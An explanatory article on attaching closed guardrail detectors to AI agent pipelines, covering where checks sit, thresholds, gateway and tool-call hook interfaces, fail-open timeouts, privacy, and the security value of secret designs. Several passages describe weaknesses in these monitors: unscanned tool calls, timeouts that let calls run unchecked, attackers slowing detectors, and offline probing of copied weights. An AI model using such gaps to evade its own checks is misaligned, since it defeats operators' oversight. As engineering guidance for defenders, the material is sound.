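# Can independent safety components be attached to AI pipelines without publishing how their detectors work?

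## What is an independent safety component, and what can its maker withhold?

An independent safety component is a filter, classifier or rule engine that inspects an AI model's inputs, outputs or planned actions and is made or run separately from the model. Companies already offer such components without publishing how they work. OpenAI runs a free moderation service that rates any text or image a developer sends to it. Microsoft applies a filter by default to the language models it sells through its Azure cloud, and Amazon sells a similar product, Bedrock Guardrails. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) classes all three as black boxes. The customer sends in text, and the service compares a risk score with a preset threshold to determine whether the text passes. Closed components can therefore be attached to AI pipelines, but how much anyone outside the maker's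 company can know about them is still an open question.

A guardrail is a runtime check outside the main model that allows, blocks, edits or flags an item. The detector is the part that decides whether the item is harmful or against policy. Its signal is whatever it outputs about that item, such as a verdict, category or score. A detector is closed if people can use it through an interface while its rules, training data, thresholds or weights (the numbers a model learns in training) stay secret.

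### Where a guardrail sits

A company might use an AI assistant to pay invoices. An employee types a request, called the prompt. Software fetches the invoice and the supplier's record and adds them to the model's input, a step called retrieval. The model then writes a tool call, a structured instruction to another program, in this case to pay a given sum into a given account. The payment program sends back a response, and the model writes its answer to the employee. A guardrail can sit at each of these handovers. The table compares the positions in NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, the documentation for a guardrail software library, with those Microsoft supports.

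| Position | What the guardrail inspects | NVIDIA's term | Microsoft's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The user's request | Input rail | User input |
| Retrieval | Documents fetched for the model | Retrieval rail | No separate position |
| Tool call | The action and the data it would send | Execution rail | Tool call (preview, agents only) |
| Tool response | What the other program returned | Execution rail | Tool response (preview, agents only) |
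| Output | The answer to the user | Output rail | Output |

NVIDIA also has a "dialog rail", which steers a conversation over several turns and so has no single place on this path.

A detector can catch only what it scans, and gaps in its coverage are easy to overlook. In one of Microsoft's examples, an operator has put a guardrail against violent content on a model. An agent (a model that acts through tools) built on that model has a second guardrail, which covers only the prompt and the output. The agent's guardrail replaces the model's entirely, so nothing scans the tool calls. According to OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, OpenAI's service covers the arguments and results of tool calls but not the tools' names and descriptions. If the application streams its answer to the user word by word, the service's scores arrive only once the whole answer is complete, by which time the user may have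 read it.

### Kinds of detector

The simplest detector is a list of fixed rules. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied one with 174 rules, each a text pattern to look for in an agent's proposed action. Rules are fast and repeatable, but they do badly on anything their writers didn't anticipate. This set missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in each of two collections that its developers had used to tune or patch it, but 53% in a third, which was about cloud systems, an area the rules didn't target.

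Most commercial services use small trained classifiers instead. The maker trains a neural network on many labelled examples to score each new item. A third option is to use a general language model as a judge, which receives a written policy and the item and writes a verdict, sometimes with reasons. Kuamr and colleagues say such judges are typically five to ten times slower than classifiers. Judges are easier to redirect, since changing the policy means editing text. But OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, which covers one such judge model, says that a classifier trained on thousands of examples will probably do better on its own task.

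Probes work differently, because they never read the text at all. As a language model processes a prompt it produces, for every token (a word or piece of a word), a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small model trained on those numbers. In the simplest version, which Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use as a baseline, the probe multiplies the activations *x* of each token by a learned set of weights *w* and averages over the *n* tokens of the prompt:

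score = (1/*n*) · (*w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ)

Averaging over a long prompt dilutes a short harmful passage, so one of Kramár and colleagues' improved designs uses the highest-scoring tokens. The probe adds very little computation because the main model already computes the activations it uses. They also tried a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and a language model classifies the uncertain ones. The cascade used the language model on about 8% of items and made fewer errors than either part alone, though the error bars are wide. Google has put probes of this kind into Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

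A probe needs the main model's activations, which limits who can supply one. If the model's weights are secret, the developer must either build the probe itself or give the supplier access to the model's internals. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can fit a probe to it. Rules, classifiers and judges need only the text, so an outside company can sell them for any model.

### The threshold and its two errors

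Most detectors give a score, and the guardrail acts when the score is above a threshold. Suppose a detector receives 1,000 items, 100 harmful and 900 harmless. The figures below are invented, and only the threshold differs between the columns.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items flagged | 90 | 70 |
| Harmful items missed | 10 | 30 |
| Harmless items flagged | 45 | 9 |
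| Harmless items passed | 855 | 891 |
| Recall | 90 / 100 = 90% | 70 / 100 = 70% |
| False-positive rate | 45 / 900 = 5% | 9 / 900 = 1% |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the detector catches, and the miss rate is the share it misses (10% and 30% here). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. Raising the threshold lowers both recall and the false-positive rate, so neither is informative alone. For example, a detector that flags everything has perfect recall. Where to set the threshold depends on which error is worse. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* recommends favouring recall for child safety or clinical tools, and letting harmless content through for consumer chat.

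The share of flags that are false alarms also depends on the mix of traffic. If only 10 of the 1,000 items were harmful, the detector in the left-hand column, unchanged, would catch 9 of them and wrongly flag about 50 others, so roughly five flags in six would be false alarms.

### Four meanings of "independent"

Engineers had trouble with the word "independent" long before language models. NASA, which has independent agents assess mission software, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence, and the National Academies described independence as the "most misunderstood" aspect of such assessments. An independent detector can be one with its own code, its own training data, its own supplier, or its own authority to block, and a product can have any one of these without the others.

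Separate code is the easiest kind of independence to arrange. SE-ML's *Use an Independent Verification Layer for ML Outputs*, from a catalogue of engineering practices, recommends that the checker share no code, weights or runtime dependencies with the model, so that a corrupted update to the model can't also disable the check. This is sound advice, but a checker that runs separately can still share training with the model. For example, an operator can run gpt-oss-safeguard as a separate program, but OpenAI made it by further training its general model gpt-oss. If gpt-oss is also the main model, the two share most of their training and may well share blind spots.

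Buying from a different supplier adds less independence than one would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected from random choice. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate models regardless of who made them.

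Yang's measurements are closer to this case than those exam questions, since they cover 560 agent actions that a guardrail should block. Two language-model judges from one vendor each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors were unrelated, both would miss the same action about 1.1% of the time, but both missed 5.2%. The rule list missed more on its own (13.4%), yet together with one of those judges it missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from unrelated errors. Pairing judges from different vendors brought little improvement. On this evidence, a rule list and a judge from one company may protect better than two judges from different companies, provided the rules cover the domain at all. I would be cautious about the 1.3%, though, because it represents only seven missed actions, no attacker was adapting to the guardrails, and Yang's formal test did not establish independence even for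 the rule-and-judge pairs.

Whether a detector can block an answer is separate from how independent it is. OpenAI's moderation service cannot block answers. The main model generates its answer as usual, and OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy. For models, Microsoft lets an operator choose between a guardrail that only annotates and one that also blocks, and only customers with Microsoft's approval may switch the content filters off. A probe in Gemini comes from the same company as the model and reads the model's activations, so it has about as little technical independence as a detector can have. Yet it can stop an answer, unlike an outside service that only returns a score.

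### What a maker can publish or keep back

A maker decides separately whether to keep each of at least seven items secret: the detector's interface, the policy it enforces, its measured performance, its thresholds, its architecture (the type and size of model), its weights and its training data. Two OpenAI products lie near opposite ends of the range from secrecy to openness. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes omni-moderation, the model behind the free service. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reported that anyone may download, modify and deploy gpt-oss-safeguard under the Apache 2.0 licence. The table follows OpenAI's documentation for developers.

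| Item | omni-moderation | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Public: flags, categories, scores | Public: prompt format, verdict, reasoning |
| Policy | 13 categories, each with a short description | The operator writes it |
| Performance | One figure per category, from September 2024 | Operators can measure it on their own machines |
| Thresholds | Not given | The operator defines what counts as a violation |
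| Architecture | Not given | Public, in sizes of 117 and 21 billion parameters |
| Weights | Secret | Public |
| Training data | General description of sources and labelling | Not given beyond the parent model, gpt-oss |

The closed product's maker publishes a fair amount of information about it, while the open product's maker still does not disclose the training data. Microsoft's filter falls between them. Microsoft describes the design only as "neural multiclass classification models", but it publishes four harm categories with four severity levels, and operators choose the level at which the filter acts.

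Published information can also be less useful than it looks. OpenAI reports performance as the area under the precision-recall curve, with scores from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that are flagged. The measure summarises both over all possible thresholds, with 1 as a perfect result, so a developer can't work out from these figures the recall or false-positive rate at the threshold that sets the flag. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the model behind the service and warns that policies built on its scores may need recalibration, so the exact version in use is also worth disclosing.

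Even a documented setting can have a misleading label. Microsoft labels the setting that flags content "at low severity and above" as the least restrictive, although it must flag more than the settings that start at medium or high severity. An operator would be wise to try a few test items before trusting the label.

### Who wants to know what

The maker builds the detector and wants to learn how it performs in real use while keeping competitors from copying it. The operator runs the AI pipeline and needs recall and false-positive rate on its own traffic, the delay each check adds, and notice of changes. It also needs to know what a new detector would add to the checks already in place, which a vendor's headline accuracy doesn't show. When Yang added a pack of cloud rules to the rule list, the list's own miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the pack caught nothing that the three judges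 also in use had missed.

Users, whose messages the detector inspects, have a narrower interest. They want to know whether it flagged a message, under which rule, and how to contest a mistake. An auditor checks the maker's claims on behalf of someone else and wants enough access to find failures that the maker missed or did not report.

One organisation often holds several of these roles. OpenAI makes both the main model and the detector for many of its customers. Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, whose guardrail is among the products they compare. Artificial Analysis produced its benchmark in partnership with NVIDIA, whose models it tested, though it describes the analysis as independent. These ties don't make the results wrong, but a buyer should know about them before treating either comparison as an audit.

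The attacker and the auditor both want to find harmful items that the detector lets through, and a list of such items is equally useful to each.

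## How is a closed detector connected to an AI pipeline?

Connecting a closed detector takes little more than an agreed format for requests and responses. The operator's software sends an item to a web address, the detector at that address returns a verdict, and the operator's software acts on that verdict. The exchange doesn't include an explanation of how the detector reached it.

Office networks have used closed virus scanners in this way for more than twenty years. A web proxy, the machine that relays an office's internet traffic, can pass a downloaded file to a separate scanner before the user receives it. A common protocol for this is ICAP, which lets the proxy send a web message to another server and get it back, usually modified. ICAP was already in widespread use when Elson and Cerpa published its specification, *Internet Content Adaptation Protocol (ICAP)* (2003). Trellix's *About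 ICAP* describes a current malware-scanning appliance that a customer can set up as an ICAP server. The protocol standardises the messages and leaves the scanning method to the scanner's maker. Guardrail interfaces do the same, but an agent's action is often harder to classify than a file because its safety can depend on what the user asked for.

### Four ways to attach it

With a direct call, the application itself sends text to the detector maker's service and acts on the reply. OpenAI's moderation service works this way, and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers a similar call for Bedrock Guardrails. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) explains that the request identifies a guardrail and its version and specifies whether the text came from the user or the model. The reply shows whether the guardrail intervened and under which policy, and includes masked text or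 a stock refusal where one applies. No language model has to run, so the operator can place the check anywhere, such as before the application retrieves documents. However, every application needs its own call, and a developer who forgets one leaves a gap.

A gateway is a program that relays all of a company's model traffic, so the operator has to attach the detector only once. *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints* describes a Databricks gateway, still in beta, that sends the text of the latest message and a written policy to a language model the operator has chosen as judge. The gateway blocks any message the judge flags, however low the judge's stated confidence. Databricks is still exploring connections to other companies' detectors.

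LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API* already lets any maker connect a detector to LiteLLM, a widely used gateway program, by running a web service that accepts one type of request. The gateway sends the service texts, images, tool calls and identifiers, and the service replies with an instruction to block the item, pass it or use a rewritten version. Pillar Security, for example, uses the interface to sell scanning for leaked personal data and for prompt injection (instructions hidden in a text to hijack the model).

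A gateway can check only the traffic that goes through it. NeuralTrust, whose detector also attaches to LiteLLM, warns that the check misses requests sent straight to a model provider and commands that an agent runs on a developer's own machine. Coverage can also depend on a setting. Another gateway, agentgateway, can pass the content of tool calls to Amazon's detector, but by default it passes only the system prompt and ordinary message text.

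The detector can also run as a separate process beside the application, on the operator's own machines. The interface need not change, because a gateway such as LiteLLM only needs an address, which can be local. Users' text can then stay inside the operator's network, but the maker has to give the operator a copy of the detector.

The last pattern is a hook before each tool call. It matters most for agents, because a tool call can send an email, update a record or start a workflow, and Microsoft compares this power to running code. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, the agent contacts an outside detector every time before it uses a tool. According to Microsoft's developer instructions, the request can include the user's message, the chat history, the results of earlier tool calls, the agent's reason for choosing the tool and the exact values it would send. The reply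 needs only one field, which is true to block the call and false to allow it. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell detectors that attach to this hook.

| Interface | What the detector receives | What it must return | Time limit | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | Text or images | Flag, categories, scores | Up to the developer | Up to the developer |
| AWS ApplyGuardrail | Text or images, and their source | Action and policy results | Up to the developer | Up to the developer |
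| Databricks gateway | Text of the latest message, written policy | Flag | 15 seconds, tried up to twice | Blocks |
| LiteLLM gateway | Texts, images, tool calls, user and call identifiers | One of three actions, with a reason if it blocks | Up to the operator | Blocks by default |
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | Conversation, earlier tool results, proposed call, user identifier | Block or allow | 1 second | Allows by default |

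None of these interfaces requires the maker to reveal the detector's weights, rules or training data. LiteLLM and Copilot Studio don't require an error rate either, so an operator can attach an outside detector knowing little more than its web address.

### One call, from request to release

In *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks*, Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026) give the example of an office agent that may read internal prices but may send a customer only the public ones. They also built SealCall, which holds an agent's tool calls while an outside service checks them. Its procedure would apply to the price list as follows.

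1. An employee tells the agent to send a customer the public price list. The agent finds two lists in the company's files and proposes an email to the right customer with the internal list attached.
2. A control program belonging to the operator holds the email and saves an exact copy of the proposed call. It also computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, from the tool's name, the call's identifier, a number that it uses only once, and the expected version of the system's state. The hash identifies this request.
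3. The control program queries the detector about the call, using the employee's instruction, the proposed email and the relevant history, including the source of the attachment. SealCall encrypts this material, while the commercial services described above work on readable text.
4. The detector returns its result, and the control program turns it into a decision to allow or block.
5. The control program checks that the result arrived in time, that it belongs to this request and that the state hasn't changed. If all three hold and the decision is "allow", it sends the saved copy. Otherwise the email stays blocked.

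Whether a real detector would stop this email depends first on what it receives. Databricks' gateway does not forward the content of tool calls, so its judge might get only a harmless sentence such as "I'm sending the price list now." Copilot Studio sends enough context, but the detector may not use it. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector* states that the company's product analyses only the tool's name and inputs. Those inputs would be enough to catch Microsoft's sample case, in which an agent's email to a customer also has a hacker's address in the BCC field. In the price-list case, the address is correct. A rule against attaching files marked "internal" might catch the email, but the tool's inputs don't show that the employee asked for the public version.

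Full context doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. Luo and colleagues wrote 80 situations, each with a safe and an unsafe version that shared the same proposed call and history and differed only in the authorisation, such as the permitted recipient or purpose. They worded each version in two ways, which gave four cases per situation. SealCall did not get all four right in any of the 80 situations.

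Its results on 1,252 calls from public test collections look much better, with an F1 score of 0.812 at one threshold setting (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). But a simple classifier given only the tool's name scored 0.846 on the same calls. A good score on these collections is therefore weak evidence that a detector would stop the price-list email, where the tool is ordinary and whether to stop the email depends on the employee's instruction.

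### Why the decision must belong to one call

Suppose the agent had attached the public list and the detector had allowed the email. If the control program recorded only that the agent may email this customer, the agent could use the same permission a minute later to send the internal list. The agent could also swap the attachment after the check but before the email is sent. Even an unchanged call can become unsafe. If the email attaches whatever file is at a shared address, a colleague might replace the public list with an internal draft while the detector is still working, and the verdict would be wrong by the time the email went out.

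SealCall has a separate defence against each of these. The single-use number stops the agent from reusing an old permission. Sending the saved copy instead of requesting the call from the agent again prevents the swap. The state version detects the replaced file if the operator counts that file as part of the state. If the control program can't determine whether an action took effect, perhaps because the connection dropped, it stops further calls of that type. SealCall passed all 36 tests that Luo and colleagues ran on replayed results, altered calls, outdated state and failures, but the set is small and Luo and colleagues also developed the system.

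The commercial interfaces leave the platform to match each verdict to the call it judges. Neither LiteLLM's reply format nor Copilot Studio's has a field for the call's identifier. This causes little trouble while the gateway or agent waits on one connection for one answer, but an operator who stores verdicts for reuse, or queues held calls for human approval, has to add a link between each verdict and its call.

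### What the operator must settle in advance

Operators cannot read a closed detector's code and weights to work out what an update changed, so they have to settle questions like this by contract and configuration.

**Versions.** OpenAI's *Moderations* shows that a developer can request either the latest moderation model or a dated one. An application that always uses the latest can change behaviour when OpenAI updates the model. If it blocks text at a score of 0.8 and a new model gives slightly lower scores, more harmful text will pass even if the threshold stays the same. AWS requires a guardrail version in every call, but AWS's *Deploy your guardrail* describes a version as a snapshot of the operator's configuration. Saving the settings doesn't by itself keep the underlying classifiers the same, so an operator should ask AWS whether those can change under the same version number.

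A detector pinned to an old version won't recognise new attacks, so a sensible contract would give the operator notice of each update and a period in which both versions run. Luo and colleagues treat the detector's data, the software that prepares its input and the threshold as one package, and require a new validation when any part changes. An operator can revalidate only if the maker announces the changes.

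**Time limits.** The limits in the table range from one second in Copilot Studio to a total of 30 seconds at Databricks. Retries lengthen the wait, so a five-second limit with one retry in LiteLLM can hold a request for ten seconds. A short limit can rule out more elaborate detectors. On a single processor thread, a full SealCall check took 0.66 seconds on average, but one in twenty took about 1.16 seconds or more, excluding network delay. In Copilot Studio, at least those checks would miss the one-second limit, and by default the agent would carry out the calls unchecked.

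When a check can't be completed, some software blocks the item (failing closed) and some lets it through (failing open). The LiteLLM gateway fails closed unless the operator changes one of two settings. The narrower setting lets traffic through when the gateway can't reach the detector, and the broader one lets it through on any error, even a garbled reply. OpenAI's reply may contain an error instead of scores, and careless code could treat the missing flag as a pass.

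Copilot Studio's behaviour is less clear. On its page for administrators, Microsoft describes a setting that blocks the query if the detector is late or returns an error. But according to both that page and the developer instructions, the tool will run if no decision arrives within one second. An operator who relies on the blocking setting should test it by slowing the detector down on purpose.

Failing open gives an attacker a reason to slow the detector down, for example with very long inputs. Failing closed means that an outage at the detector's maker also stops the operator's service. For payments or confidential files, stopping the service is usually less harmful than letting unchecked messages through, but a low-risk chat tool may do better to let them through and log them.

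**Observation before enforcement.** Databricks has a "Log" mode, in which the guardrail records its verdicts but blocks nothing, and NeuralTrust tells its customers to start in a similar mode. Such a trial matters because a threshold set on one collection of items may not suit another. Luo and colleagues set SealCall's threshold to keep false positives at or below 10% on one set of calls, but the rate was 15% on the test calls. In a trial, the operator's staff can review every flag and count the false alarms. Misses are harder to find because they aren't flagged, so staff also need to read a sample of the unflagged items or plant some harmful ones.

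Reviewers need records that link each verdict to the request behind it. Databricks provides this link through an identifier shared by its request and verdict logs. But a guardrail in Log mode that fails or times out silently lets the item through, so a trial could show few flagged items because the detector was down.

The operator also has to decide who can switch the detector off, loosen it or release a call that it blocked. LiteLLM's *Team Bring-Your-Own Guardrails* describes how a developer registers a detector and an administrator approves or rejects it. However, in one example for LiteLLM's generic interface, a developer sends a custom threshold of 0.9 with a single request. If the maker's service accepts that value, any application developer could weaken the check without asking the administrator. When a person releases a blocked call, the release should cover only that call and leave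 a record of who approved it and why.

### The operator's secrets

The operator normally has to show its users' text to the detector's maker, even though the maker keeps the detector secret from the operator. In the price-list case, an outside service checking whether the internal prices may leave the company could receive those prices itself. Luo and colleagues call this "audit-induced privacy exposure" and point out that it occurs even when the detector blocks the call.

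A pipeline can send a detector more data than the check requires. Copilot Studio sends CrowdStrike the chat history and the results of earlier tool calls, which CrowdStrike's product doesn't analyse. A LiteLLM request has fields for the user's identifier and email address. Microsoft warns that an outside provider may store the data in another region, and makes the operator responsible for ensuring that the provider's terms meet the law.

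Banks face a similar problem with hosted language models. FINOS's *Model-interaction zero-trust guardrails*, from a catalogue of controls for financial firms, lists the danger that an institution loses control of data it has sent to a provider without limits on retention or guarantees of deletion. A contract for a hosted detector should include both. An operator can also remove names and account numbers before it sends the text, though this may remove evidence the detector needs. For example, no detector could find the hacker in the hidden-copy field if the recipient's address had been removed. The operator could also encrypt its queries, but this takes more computing time.

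The maker can instead supply a sealed copy of the detector, a locked program or appliance that runs on the operator's machines and answers queries without revealing its contents.

| | Hosted by the maker | Sealed copy with the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Users' text | Goes to the maker | Can stay with the operator |
| Detector's files | Stay with the maker | Are on machines the operator controls |
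| Updates | The maker can install them at any time | The operator can choose when to install them |
| New attacks | The maker can learn from all its customers' traffic | The maker learns what customers report |
| Heavy or suspicious querying | The maker can notice and limit it | The maker may never know |
| Outage at the maker | Stops the checks | Need not affect them |

For an operator with confidential files, the sealed copy is better on most of these rows, but it moves the risk to the maker. Encrypting the detector's files protects them on the disk, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt them to run the program, and someone with full control of the machine can then copy them from its memory. The operator, or an intruder on its network, could also test the copy continuously to learn what it misses. A licence can forbid both the copying and the testing, but the maker would have trouble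 detecting a breach.

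## Does a secret design make a detector safer?

A maker who worries that a customer will copy a sealed detector or test it endlessly assumes that the detector protects less once outsiders know how it works. That assumption is true for some parts of a detector, such as its weights, but largely false for others, such as its policy.

### The case for secrecy

Someone with an exact copy of a detector can test as many wordings of a harmful request as they like on their own machine, where the maker can't see the attempts, and then send the real service only a wording that passed. If the detector is hosted, they have to send every attempt to the maker, who can count the attempts, close the account and train the next version on them. Publishing the weights gives up this advantage for good, because the maker can't recall them.

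Training data can itself be dangerous or private. A classifier meant to recognise instructions for making a nerve agent learns from such instructions or close imitations of them. Other detectors may learn from real users' messages, which can contain medical details or threats against named people. Keeping this data secret protects people even if it doesn't make the detector more accurate.

The design is also a commercial asset. Labelled examples are expensive, and a competitor with the weights could offer the same detector without paying for them. In a 2006 article, Peter Swire, a law professor and former chief counsellor for privacy in the Clinton administration, treated security and commerce as largely independent motives. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, the security motive depends on whether disclosure helps or hurts protection,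 while the competitive motive depends on whether secrecy helps the company win in the market.

A company can easily present a commercial motive for secrecy as a security motive. A US antitrust settlement required Microsoft to give competitors information about its interfaces, except where disclosure might harm security. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, wrote in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that Microsoft was now finding many more parts of its systems relevant to security than anyone had previously thought.

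### What would be the key?

Cryptographers have long avoided relying on secret designs. In the nineteenth century the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. RSA, a cipher widely used on the internet, follows this principle. Its method is public, and each user keeps one long number, the key, private. An attacker who knows the method still has to find the key, and the designers can make it long enough that no known computer could try every possibility. A user whose key leaks can make a new one without changing the cipher.

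No part of a learned classifier does everything that a cryptographic key does. The weights come closest, because they are secret numbers on which every verdict depends. But a good key is random, whereas weights are the product of training on a task, and two makers who train on similar examples will probably get detectors with similar blind spots. An attacker may therefore learn something about a secret detector by practising on a public one. The attacker can also learn a little about the weights from each answer the detector gives, and replacing them means training and validating a new model for every customer. Most importantly, an attacker can succeed without knowing the weights, by finding one harmful item that the detector misses.

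The threshold is much easier to change, but it is a single number that anyone who sees enough verdicts can estimate. A service could also pick one of several detectors at random for each request. This would make the choice a new secret each time, as a key should be, but it wouldn't help with an item that all the detectors miss.

Makers can still apply Kerckhoffs's principle by measuring a detector's recall against testers who have its weights. They can treat any further protection from secrecy as a bonus that a leak could remove.

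### Anderson's argument that openness helps both sides equally

If an open design helps attackers find holes, it also helps defenders find and close them. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Anderson worked out which effect is larger under idealised conditions. He started from models of how software becomes more reliable as people test it. Each bug *i* has its own rate *E*ᵢ, and the chance that it is still undiscovered after *t* random tests is e^(−*E*ᵢ*t*). Testers find the obvious bugs early. After long testing, the remaining ones are those that take about as long to find as the testing has lasted, or longer, and the chance *E* that the next test exposes a failure is approximately

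*E* ≈ *K*/*t*

where *K* depends on the initial quality of the product. Doubling the amount of testing therefore halves the failure rate.

Suppose hiding the design makes every bug λ times harder to find. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. The table uses λ = 5, *K* = 1 and 10,000 hours of testing by the defenders, at one test per hour.

| Who can see the design | What the defenders' testing is worth | Attacker's average time to find a hole |
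|---|---|---|
| Defenders and attackers | 10,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
| Neither | 10,000 / 5 = 2,000 hours | 2,000 × 5 = 10,000 hours |
| Defenders only | 10,000 hours | 10,000 × 5 = 50,000 hours |
| Attackers only | 2,000 hours | 2,000 hours |

Anderson's result is that hiding a design makes no difference to security if it hinders defenders and attackers equally. The defenders leave more bugs in the product, but each bug is harder for the attacker to find, and the two effects cancel out.

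The maker of a closed detector hopes secrecy will favor defenders, because its own staff can inspect everything while attackers cannot see the design. Anderson argues that for commercial software, tens of thousands of outside testers working without the source code soon outweigh a few dozen insiders. This argument is weaker for detectors. Outside testers notice when a program crashes, and many report it, but when a detector misses a harmful request, often only the sender knows, and an attacker has no reason to tell the maker. Insiders' testing therefore counts for more, and a maker that tests hard can gain a real lead from secrecy. It loses that lead if a thief copies the weights. In this example, the attacker's average time then falls from 50,000 hours to 10,000, the same as for an open design. A maker that had relied on testers without the design would be worse off, because the time would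 fall from 10,000 hours to 2,000.

### Where the symmetry fails

Anderson's result assumes that there are enough bugs for statistical reasoning to apply, that the bugs are independent, that people find them at random, and that the maker fixes each one as soon as someone finds it. Detectors surely have enough errors, but the other assumptions are doubtful.

A detector's misses are seldom independent, because one way of disguising a request may work for hundreds of requests. Such correlated flaws can make a secret design brittle. Banks protect cash-machine PINs with special processors whose design was obscure. For about 20 years, few people outside the payment industry studied these processors, so the lack of published attacks was not evidence that they were secure. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and Anderson judged that the technology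 had become largely ineffective.

Repairs are slower and less certain in practice than in the model. According to a study that Anderson cites, IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time someone reported them. His own team gave one vendor nine months' warning, and the vendor spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame. The maker of a hosted detector can at least update every customer at once. But Anderson's proof also requires that no old bugs return, and retraining a classifier on new attacks can make it miss items it used to catch.

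Attackers also have an advantage that neither secrecy nor openness removes. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker needs only one bug, and can find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, but the chance that they include the one the attacker uses is only about one in a thousand. A detector that must judge every possible sentence is more like this system than like a short program, so fixing its misses one by one is unlikely to be enough.

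Evidence from ordinary software suggests that openness changes the timing of attacks more than their number. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared fully disclosed flaws with flaws disclosed to a limited group. Full disclosure made attacks begin sooner, spread faster and reach more targets. An LSE blog post on the research adds that the total number of attacks was about the same, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner, apparently as defenders adopted countermeasures. The study covered individual flaws that could be fixed, so it is only weak evidence for publishing a detector's weights. An early attack is also worse if a single success could do great harm.

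### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

In an early draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), Swire asks why soldiers hide their defences while programmers often publish theirs. He compares a covered pit with a hidden camera. The pit may catch the first intruder, but the intruder's friends see the fall and walk around it next time. The camera can record many intruders without any of them learning where it is. Secrecy therefore works best if attackers come only once, learn little from each attempt and don't share what they learn. A defender can restore some of the surprise by moving the pits between attacks.

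A detector that visibly blocks requests is like the pit, because senders learn from a refusal that their wording failed. They can try again with almost no effort and post whatever succeeds. A detector that silently flags conversations for later review is closer to the camera, and secrecy protects it for longer. For the same reason, Swire thought that security alone probably didn't justify opening up government surveillance software, although accountability might. A maker can make attacks on a blocking detector more like first attacks by limiting accounts and changing the detector often.

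His 2004 article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, distinguishes four cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: secrecy hardly matters | Open source: publish |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep secret | Information sharing: weigh one against the other |

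Disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them, when nobody can inform them without also informing attackers, and when no central authority can install better defences for them. An open-weight detector running on thousands of operators' machines meets these conditions. The maker of a hosted detector controls every copy and can fix it without telling the public what was wrong, so a hosted detector is closer to the military case.

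The weak point of Swire's 2004 article is that it is hard to estimate how much an attacker learns from each attempt. The Shostack + Friends Blog praised the article in draft but objected that this is harder than Swire allowed. A detector's maker has the same difficulty, because it can't easily tell an attacker's trial run from an ordinary user rephrasing a blocked question.

### The price of opacity

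Secrecy can also make a classifier less accurate, even if nobody attacks it. This argument comes from strategic classification, the study of classifiers whose subjects can change their data to get a better result. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a bank that classifies loan applicants.

Suppose the bank wants to lend to people whose true credit score is at least 50, and anyone can raise their score by up to 10 points before the effort stops being worthwhile. If the bank announces a bar of 60, everyone with a true score of 50 or more can reach it and nobody else can, so every decision is correct. Now suppose the bank keeps the bar at 60 but hides it, and applicants guess from their friends' results that it is 57. People with true scores between 50 and 57 raise them to 57 and stop, and those between 57 and 60 do nothing. The bank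 rejects all of them, even though they deserved loans, because their guess was 3 points too low.

Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as

price of opacity = err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*)

Here *f* is the bank's classifier and *f̂* is the applicants' estimate of it. The first term is the bank's error rate when applicants respond to their estimate, and the second is its error rate when they know the real classifier. A positive value means that hiding the classifier made it less accurate.

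They prove that hiding the classifier must raise the error rate if it changes the decision for a share of people more than twice the open classifier's error rate. For example, suppose the open classifier is wrong about 2% of applicants and hiding it changes the decision for 10%. At most 2 of those 10 points can be corrected mistakes. The other 8 or more are new mistakes, so the error rate rises by at least 6 points.

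They also simulated applicants' behaviour on 20,222 loan records from the lending site Prosper. Hiding the classifier raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when each applicant could learn from only a few examples, and still by about 4 points when each had 4,096. But hiding it can also lower the error rate, because applicants' wrong guesses sometimes cancel out the bank's mistakes.

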